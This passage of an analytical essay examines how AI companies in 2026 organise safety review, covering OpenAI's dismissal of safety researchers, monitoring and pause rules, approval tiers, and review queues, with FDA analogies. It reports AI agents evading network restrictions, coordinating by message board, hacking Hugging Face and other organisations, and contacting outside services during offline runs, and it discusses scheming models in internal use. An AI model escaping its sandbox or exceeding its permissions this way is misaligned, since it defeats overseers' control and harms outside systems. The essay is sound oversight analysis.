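Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On September 1, the news site The Information published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Investigators later asked to see the three researchers' phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the source and wanted to read the researchers' messages to him. Hindustan Times reported that some of the researchers had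 set their messages to disappear.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI had not approved Signal, the messaging app they used, but said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In a note in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders denied that OpenAI dismisses anyone for raising concerns, and said the breach went further than the researchers' public letter had described.

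#### The researchers' account

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Balesni says that OpenAI had permitted the conversation with Greenblatt about readable reasoning, and that the version Greenblatt saw contained no company secrets.

Korbak was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but he received no details and nothing in writing. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that talking to METR was his job and that he believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking.

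Wang was told that the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove this access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

#### What the dismissals bear on

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. As thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a company can have good legal and ethical reasons to keep such evidence private.

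The case is most relevant to whether safety staff can pass on what they know. These employees' warnings about unreadable reasoning are a good example of what embedding is supposed to achieve, because they understood the issue early and could explain it to senior colleagues. But they had no power to block the designs that worried them. The case doesn't show that merging safety with research put them at risk, because a separate safety unit would have had the same employer.

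They were also a source of information for outsiders. Korbak had told colleagues that METR might not get enough access for its investigation. OpenAI says that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Both concerns are reasonable, but Glaese was also in charge of safety. With separate executives, the head of research could have argued for secrecy and the head of safety for access, and someone above them would have had to choose.

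Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the dismissals probably did have some such effect. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is correct. The company could also give the board's safety committee written reasons for dismissing any safety researcher, and the committee could examine confidential evidence without publishing it.

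### What the sequence can show

OpenAI merged safety with research in July, when the safety teams moved under Glaese. The two employees whom Frenkel and colleagues describe had sent their warnings months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a team had noticed the message board in May. The merger therefore can't explain why executives dismissed the warnings or why the news about the message board didn't reach the right people.

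Soon after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed the training of its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. This is evidence that a company with a merged structure can restrain itself, but it doesn't show that the merger helped. TNW points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. By then, OpenAI's models had attacked another company and members of Congress were demanding answers, so a company with almost any structure might have slowed training.

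Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of OpenAI's reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the departures of the heads of safety systems and ethics, the chief futurist, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. If OpenAI became more or less cautious in the second half of 2026, the cause could be the new reporting lines, the new people, the attack or the coming share sale.

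TNW proposes watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. That would test openness, but a company could be open and still have poor safety review. Better evidence would come from records of when safety staff first saw each model, what they warned about, how long managers took to respond and what changed as a result. Outside evaluators could compare those records for several models from before July 2026 and several from after. Even then, models are changing so fast that any difference might have little to do with the reorganisation.

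### Embedded staff to fix problems, a separate approver to decide

The arguments for embedding are mostly about finding and fixing problems, while the arguments against it are mostly about approval. A company can give these jobs to different people. The table shows what would happen in the earlier example of 90 safe and 10 unsafe proposals if embedded staff made five of the unsafe ones safe. In the second row, the embedded staff also make the final decision, and because they like their colleagues, they approve 40% of the remaining unsafe proposals instead of 20%.

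| Arrangement | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded staff; one independent reviewer decides | 81 | 2 |
| Embedded staff fix half the unsafe proposals and then decide | 85.5 | 2 |
| Embedded staff fix half; one independent reviewer decides | 85.5 | 1 |
| Embedded staff fix half; two independent reviewers must agree | 77 | 0.2 |

With these numbers, the embedded staff's leniency cancels out all the protection from their fixes. Giving the final decision to someone else restores that protection without losing any safe proposals. The real numbers are unknown, and embedded staff who are only slightly lenient would still do more good than harm as approvers. If someone else decides, though, the company doesn't need to know how lenient they are.

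A safety unit could employ and promote the safety staff embedded in research, post them to a research team for a year or so, and then bring them back. They would take daily direction from the research team but wouldn't depend on it for their next job. They should send any unresolved concerns, in their own words, to the approver and the head of research at the same time.

Like any second reviewer, the approver still needs some independent evidence, which here means tests that the embedded staff had no part in designing.

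Researchers may see embedded staff as informers and stop confiding in them, which would destroy the main advantage of embedding them. The staff could reduce this risk by showing researchers each written concern before sending it, and by passing on only what the team hasn't fixed. Some researchers will still be guarded, so a company should expect to lose some information.

A company could also let any embedded safety specialist stop a training run but require the separate approver's agreement to restart it. Someone close to the work can order a stop quickly, and a short, unnecessary stop wastes only some computing time. Restarting a dangerous run could do far more harm, so the decision should go to someone who isn't under deadline pressure. OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face incident it has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish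 within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says it is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it.

Outside evaluators can't fully replace either role. When Anthropic agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give METR staff access like an employee's, it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories. One exception was model architectures, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak, Hindustan Times reported. But the architecture may determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, so the company needs someone inside to examine it and someone with the same access but no stake in the design who can reject it.

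Premise 5 is therefore doubtful if the reviewer sees only what the research team submits, and much more plausible if the reviewer has colleagues inside the team and can run independent tests. Having both embedded staff and an outside reviewer takes more skilled people than either arrangement alone, and such people are scarce. A company with only a few could put most of them in the research teams and keep one or two outside with the authority to refuse approval.

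## Risks that arise before release, during research

Premise 6, that little harm can happen before the sign-off, is still reasonable for most experiments. In those cases, researchers can explore freely, and a separate approver only has to examine finished models. The premise no longer fits the most capable models, because in 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing.

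### Why approval at release once made sense

A few years ago, a language model in development could do little more than produce text for the researchers testing it. A failed experiment wasted some computing time. The harms that most worried people, such as a criminal using the model to plan an attack, could happen only after outsiders had access. Reviewers at release could also examine the finished model rather than guess what it would be like.

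Developers now give models tools that let them run programs, search the web and work for hours without help. A model with tools can damage other computers during training if the barriers around it fail. Companies also use new models in their internal research long before customers get them.

Safety tests also add risk. To find out the worst a model could do, testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions will have and give the model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice system. These tests have to happen before the sign-off because the approver needs the results. Running more tests gives the approver more information but also increases the risk.

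### Break-ins during training and testing

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it never intended to release. OpenAI says it had turned off internet access and communication between agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) for many of the training tasks, but the agents found ways around both restrictions. In July, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems, and one of these research models was mainly responsible.

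A sign-off at release couldn't have prevented this, however independent the approver, because nobody was ever going to release that model.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the cybersecurity tests when agents overloaded an internal system at the start of July. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The people in charge still didn't know about the agents' message board. By July 11, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert.

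According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of frontier models, which it considered its riskiest work. It did not monitor all of the other training runs and tests in which models used tools. These priorities were sensible, but they left gaps in the part of the company where staff were deliberately testing how well models could hack.

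On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Monitoring at the time was therefore not good enough to stop the break-ins, since it took a review of old records to find them. Meta's Muse model also hacked a company during a test that an outside security firm was running, so a company's rules for research need to cover its contractors as well as its own staff.

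In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it revealed that it had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Outsiders could not have known about the pause when Anthropic gave its assurance, because a research pause, unlike a delayed launch, is invisible unless the company announces it.

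### OpenAI's August slowdown

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each workload (a training run, test or other job) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

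According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its Astra model, so on August 7 it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

When OpenAI described the whole slowdown on August 18, including the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff were doing smaller runs first to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra workloads were also still waiting for secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into those environments first.

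Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and it had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause at the Critical threshold. The pause may therefore be partly due to a rule that OpenAI wrote before it had such a model.

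Clearing each workload separately amounted to an approval system for research, set up in an emergency. Work that had been free to run now needed approval before it could resume. OpenAI didn't say who made these decisions, or whether those people were independent of the teams whose work was waiting.

#### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more kinds of research.

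| Activity | Before the attack | By August 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment of frontier models | A main focus of monitoring | Monitored, including all use of Astra with tools |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Frontier runs were a main focus; coverage of others was incomplete | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tests with tools | Coverage incomplete | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |

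Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). It passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. They then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. Even if everyone keeps to these times, dangerous activity could continue for about an hour.

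Paging all three teams at once makes it less likely that one team will again have information the others need but don't have. The burden of proof is also in the right place, because nobody has to show that the activity is dangerous before stopping it.

OpenAI didn't explain what happens if the research team is sure that an alert is false and the safety team isn't. The arithmetic from Premise 3 shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the three teams has a 20% chance of mistaking a real breach for a false alarm, and they judge independently. If any one team can clear the alert, a real breach gets through 49% of the time. If all three must agree to clear it, that falls to 0.8%. The teams will talk to each other and look at the same records, so the real difference would be smaller, but requiring all three to agree would still be worth it when a mistaken pause only leaves some computers idle.

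#### What happened in September

On September 20, during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline, an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. An automatic shut-off failed. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after they received the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That is five times as long as the August rule allows.

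OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring produced an alert, but an alert can only prevent harm if someone acts on it.

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had people try to break the system again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that the company said it expected to need more. These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will stop research after something goes wrong. An approver acting beforehand would have had to question the assumption about internet access, and preferably test it.

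### Models that help build the next model

Internal deployment carries a risk that builds up more slowly than a break-in. By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it may have been using the model for months to develop its successor. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, *Scientific American* reported.

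Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why this is dangerous in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the version customers get, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, AI research. They worry most about a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If staff unknowingly gave such a model research to do, it could gain access to more resources without anyone noticing. The scheming model would also have helped build the successor that an approver later examined, and possibly helped write the tests the approver used.

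Companies may have less and less reason to release their best models. A company that can automate its own researchers' work may gain more from keeping a model to itself than from selling access to it. If safety approval were required only at release, those models would then not be reviewed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. By then, Anthropic had a process for reviewing models before internal deployment. For internal use, the report lists software that can block a model's actions as a safeguard. For training and testing, it lists isolated environments and monitoring that checks the records afterwards.

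#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

To address this risk, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model, Mynavi News reported.

Amodei said that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones, and to let a regulator extend it.

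Two weeks is short compared with how long OpenAI took to understand its own models' behaviour. Agents left their first message for one another on May 12, and the alert that uncovered the attack came 68 days later, on July 19. That case involved training runs with many agents, and people looking for trouble in one finished model might work faster. Still, a 60-day wait would be much closer to those 68 days, the only example available.

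The exemption is also hard to define. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research. A tool that finds mistakes in training code, for example, would help with both. Safety research isn't necessarily the safer use, since Stix and colleagues warn about a scheming model that takes over the work of safety researchers. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic checks a model before letting staff use it for any purpose.

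The waiting period ends on the fifteenth day even if no one has learned anything, and it doesn't require anyone to approve the capability research that follows. Anthropic could have someone outside the research teams record a decision before that research begins, based on what staff found during the wait. An outside evaluator with access to usage records could then check both the dates and the kind of work the model did.

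### Assessing risk when training begins

Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported laws requiring risk assessments for models a company sells. He now wants them earlier as well, when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out mandatory tests and audits, and the authorities could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has already begun assessing the risks of its own training and internal use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

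Internal use is easier to assess than training, because the model already exists and staff can test it. When training starts, staff can only forecast what the model will be able to do and describe the barriers around it. OpenAI's September incident suggests that such descriptions can be wrong, so an assessment made at the start of training should list its assumptions and name someone who must stop the run if any of them proves false.

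thezvi supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. A company that wanted to could produce a respectable document without changing what it does. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires only a document. It is less serious if an approver can refuse to let the work begin.

Stix and colleagues had already proposed several of these ideas in 2025. They wanted companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and to test for scheming before using a model. Access would be tiered, so that staff could use the most capable models only if they needed them. A dedicated team and a board would oversee internal deployment through technical monitoring and human review, and the company would share information about its internal models with relevant government agencies.

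They drew on rules for other dangerous research, mainly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. In those fields they found risk evaluations, oversight procedures and limits on who could handle the material inside an organisation. They limited their proposals to highly advanced models with broad abilities, because small, specialised models rarely pose severe risks and strict rules for all models would hinder innovation.

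### Which research should need approval

A company could sort research by whether it can undo the effects if something goes wrong, and by whether those effects could be limited to the experiment, reach the company's systems, or reach the outside world.

Researchers could do "free" work without telling anyone. Before starting "notified" work, they would record the model, its tools, the barriers around it and who is on call. They could then start at once, but a safety reviewer could stop them. "Pre-approved" work couldn't start until someone outside the research team approved it. The table applies these three categories to five activities.

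| Activity | Can the company undo it? | How far could it reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a new training method on a small model without tools | Yes, by deleting the model | The experiment | Free |
| Reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model that runs code in an isolated environment | Yes, while the isolation holds | Company systems, if it fails | Notified |
| Having an already released model collect data from public websites | Mostly | Other organisations' websites | Notified |
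| Testing a new frontier model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards | No, if it gets out | Anyone's systems | Pre-approved |
| Letting a new frontier model change the code that trains its successor | Only partly, since faults may be hard to trace | Later models and everyone who uses them | Pre-approved |

AI agents can take actions nobody requested, even during a seemingly harmless task like collecting public data. Condon reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US government websites took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The agents revealed no secrets, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies involved. A company should probably require approval before a much more capable model does the same work.

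An activity's tier can change. A training run belongs in the notified tier only while it is isolated. If the company had used this scheme in 2026, the team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May would have had to report it, and the run would have stopped until a separate approver let it continue. The July hacking tests would also have needed approval. An approver who trusted the isolation might well have approved them, so the scheme would have helped only if that person had been told about the internet access in May.

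Researchers shouldn't choose the tier by themselves, because those who want to start soon have a reason to describe their work as harmless. The company's computing system could do much of the sorting. For example, it could block a frontier model from being combined with internet access unless the approver had entered a decision. OpenAI's monitoring rule already works partly like this, since it applies to every training run or test with tools above a fixed level of capability, whatever its purpose.

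### Would researchers have to ask permission for everything?

One objection to requiring approval during research is that good research depends on people trying things without having to justify them first. In Keum and See's experiment, people who expected a boss to assess their work came up with slightly fewer ideas, which gives the objection some support. Researchers who have to fill in a form for every small test will run fewer of them, and some discoveries start as small tests that nobody would have approved.

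The reviewer's limited time is another good reason not to require approval for every experiment. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month, of which 900 need neither notice nor approval, 85 need only notice, and 15 need approval in advance. A reviewer with 120 hours a month could spend eight hours on each of the 15. If all 1,000 needed approval, the reviewer would have about seven minutes for each and would soon be approving requests without reading them.

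The company can also approve a setup once and let researchers use it repeatedly. If a reviewer has checked an isolated environment for a particular model, later tests there don't need a new decision unless someone changes the model, its tools or the barriers. OpenAI did something similar when it cleared workloads one by one.

Experiments that need no safety approval can still have dangerous results. A researcher using a small model might discover a training method that makes models more capable but makes their reasoning impossible to read. The experiment harms nobody, and the company would want to know about the method. The company should require approval when deciding whether to use the method in a large model, which is when Anthropic already checks significant new algorithms.

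The objection gets stronger over time. After a frightening incident, a company can easily move an activity into a stricter tier, but people are reluctant to be responsible for moving it back. In a few years, most research could need approval for reasons no one remembers. A company could guard against this by having each restriction expire, perhaps after six months, unless the approver explains in writing why it should continue.

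## How much time separate approval costs

Safety approval can delay a project in three ways. Reviewers need time to examine the model (review time), the request may sit in a queue before they start (waiting time), and researchers may have to fix what the reviewers object to (rework). Premise 7 is that a company can tolerate these delays while its competitors carry on. The delay from using a separate reviewer is probably tolerable if the company employs enough reviewers. Strict standards can cause much longer delays, whoever applies them.

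### What separation adds to the delay

The delay due to separation is the extra time approval takes compared with the research team checking its own model to the same standard. The table shows this comparison for an invented example, in working days.

| Part of the delay | Research team checks its own model | Separate team applies the same standard |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 4 | 6 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 |
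| Rework | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 21 |

Separation adds 7 days here, because the reviewers have to learn about the model and handle other requests. The other 14 days come from the safety standard. The company could save 10 of those days by approving the model without fixing it, whether or not approval was separate.

In practice, a research team close to a launch would probably check its own model less strictly than a separate team would. Moving the decision to a separate team would then seem to add more than 7 days, but the extra time would come from applying the standard properly.

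### Why a busy review team is so slow

Waiting time depends mostly on how close the reviewers are to full capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the team deals with one at a time, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average time from request to decision, in weeks, is then

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests the team could review in a week if it never ran out of work, and arrivals is the average number it receives each week. The table shows a team that can review 5 requests a week, or one each working day.

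| Requests per week | Average time from request to decision | Working days spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks | 9 |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks | 49 |

From the top row to the bottom, requests rise by less than a quarter, but the delay becomes ten times as long. The reviewers work just as fast, but they no longer have quiet days to catch up after a busy week. With 5 or more requests a week, the queue would keep growing.

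Real queues differ from this one. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly one day, and longer if requests came in bunches because several teams wanted to launch before the same event.

A manager facing a ten-week delay has better options than telling the reviewers to do fewer tests. Suppose a team of five receives 4.9 requests a week, and a sixth person would raise its capacity to 6. Suppose 2.9 of those requests are routine updates that take about half a day each, and the other 2 take about 1.7 days each.

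| Change | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks |
| Shorten every review by a tenth | 1.5 weeks |
| Let automated tests clear the routine updates | 1.1 weeks for the other requests |
| Hire a sixth reviewer | 0.9 weeks |

When a team is this busy, almost anything that frees some time helps a great deal, including shortening every review. But the other two changes save more time and still let the team examine difficult models as carefully as before. The routine updates would also get a decision almost immediately.

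Short queues require reviewers with time to spare. A team of five reviewers that averages 4 requests a week and could handle 5 has nothing to review for a fifth of its time. An executive looking for savings might cut one reviewer, but capacity would then fall to 4 requests a week and the queue would grow without limit. Reviewers can also use the spare time to look into odd results that no test covers.

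### Faster research, same reviewers

A review team that easily keeps up with requests today may fall behind next year, because AI is speeding up the research that produces them. METR assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

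METR based this partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant and did not leave whole projects to it.

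The speed-up may be smaller than it appears. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

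Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The acceleration is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A company that decides how many reviewers to hire based on public launches would therefore hire them too late.

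The queue formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a team that can review 5 requests a week now receives 2.5, so a decision takes two working days on average. If requests grew in proportion to METR's estimate, the team would receive 4.75 a week and a decision would take four weeks on average. At the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, a decision would take four working days. At the top, 7 requests would arrive each week and the backlog would grow by 2 a week.

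Requests may not grow as fast as benchmark scores, and reviewers can use AI too. If AI also made reviewers 1.9 times as fast, a decision would take only about one day. A company that gives its researchers the best tools should give its reviewers the same tools and enough computing time to use them. Some of the work, such as laboratory studies or watching how a model behaves over several weeks, will still take as long as it does now.

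### What deadlines did to drug reviewers

A company might try to limit delay by giving its reviewers a deadline. The United States did this with medicines in 1992, after complaints that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow. Drug companies agreed to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, it had to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months (later 10) for others. An agency that missed its targets risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

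In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers published a correction.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Deadlines clearly changed when the agency made decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, the chance had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth.

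Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a serious new warning on the label were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but few drugs are withdrawn, so this figure is less reliable.

The researchers suspect the harm comes from the end of the process, when reviewers settle the wording of labels and plans for managing risk. A hurried reviewer may be right to approve a drug but set the wrong conditions. The same could happen with an AI model if the approver spends the last two days deciding whether to launch it and no time deciding who should have access.

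#### Later studies disagree

FDA staff found no such effect when they studied 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Neither the size of a drug's clinical trials nor how close its approval came to the deadline was associated with later warnings or withdrawals. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee these problems from the data they have.

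Two of the five researchers had also signed the 2008 criticism, and the agency has an interest in the answer. Only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 got new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drugs that received a priority review were 3.5 times as likely to get a new warning. That doesn't show that faster review is worse, because doctors accept more risk from drugs for serious illnesses, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*.

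Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, as katheride summarised in *Hot Topics* for a medical college's library. Drugs approved near their deadlines had 1.9 times as many later safety events as other drugs. However, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those reviewed more slowly. Quick reviews may go to drugs with clear evidence, but this result suggests that speed alone isn't the problem, though rushing a difficult case to meet a deadline may be.

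#### Deadlines nobody set

Reviewers also rush when they have no official deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Their official targets count days from the application, so they don't favour December. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year.

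In American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs. Cohen and colleagues checked whether drug companies were timing weak applications for December, but drugs due for a decision that month were no worse than others. The most likely explanation is that reviewers were rushing to finish pending work before the holidays.

Regulators could clear their pending applications by refusing them all. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they approve instead because approvals are visible, unlike the harm that refusals prevent. Companies and patients also complain about refusals. A safety reviewer at an AI company has the same incentives and works in the same building as the research teams.

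The researchers estimated the harm from the rush. About 77 drugs are approved each December in the United States and Europe, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reported side effects, so 20% more per drug means roughly 18,500 extra reports. If 7.6% of these are deaths, as in the American data, that is about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions give up to 9,000. But a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, and the estimate leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

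Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting drug approvals in any month to twice the recent average, or reviewing rushed approvals again in January. An AI company could likewise review its models again after a busy launch season, provided it can still withdraw them. It could also require the reviewer to answer by a deadline, and accept "not yet, because this test is missing" as an answer. If the project went ahead whenever the reviewer ran out of time, researchers would gain by submitting their evidence late.

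### Testing times and delays at AI companies

OpenAI's testing times fell sharply as its competitors caught up. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to test new models, instead of the months they used to get. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

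The shorter times don't prove that the tests got worse, because automation can speed up testing without weakening it. But a company that sets the launch date first and gives testers whatever time is left creates the kind of deadline that may have harmed drug reviews.

Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, days before it planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior safety staff feared that the model could help someone make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic's testers, who were working on the problem with outside biosecurity experts, offered to go without sleep and finish within 72 hours. Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and gave them more time.

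The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful" because competitors were hurrying to release their own models and Anthropic was in the middle of raising billions of dollars. The reviewers offered to rush, but Amodei stopped them, although as chief executive he had the most to gain from an early launch. A company can't count on its chief executive to do this. Most of this account comes from Amodei.

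Anthropic's later delays were longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

| Date | Developer | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety tests before the launch of GPT-4o | About a week |
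| February 2025 | Anthropic | Extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Time for some testers to examine new models | Days |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos held back | About four months |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Start of pretraining postponed | At least six weeks |

None of these figures measures how much time separate approval adds. In the Claude 3.7 case, the testers set aside all their other work, so there was no queue, and the chief executive made the decision. As for the six-week delay, a research department that took security and alignment equally seriously would also have had to wait.

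#### How much progress six weeks costs

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, six weeks of work now produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did before, so a delay of the same length sets the company back further. But Anthropic postponed only one training run and continued its other research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay would slow worldwide AI progress very little, but it would also give the world very little extra time to prepare. Its main value would come from what Anthropic does in those weeks to make its own model safer.

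Outsiders can't check how long the delay is because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knows the original start date and will see the new one. In October, the company had already told prospective investors about a delay of "more than a month" and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, WPXI reported. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock the same day.

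#### The cost of monitoring

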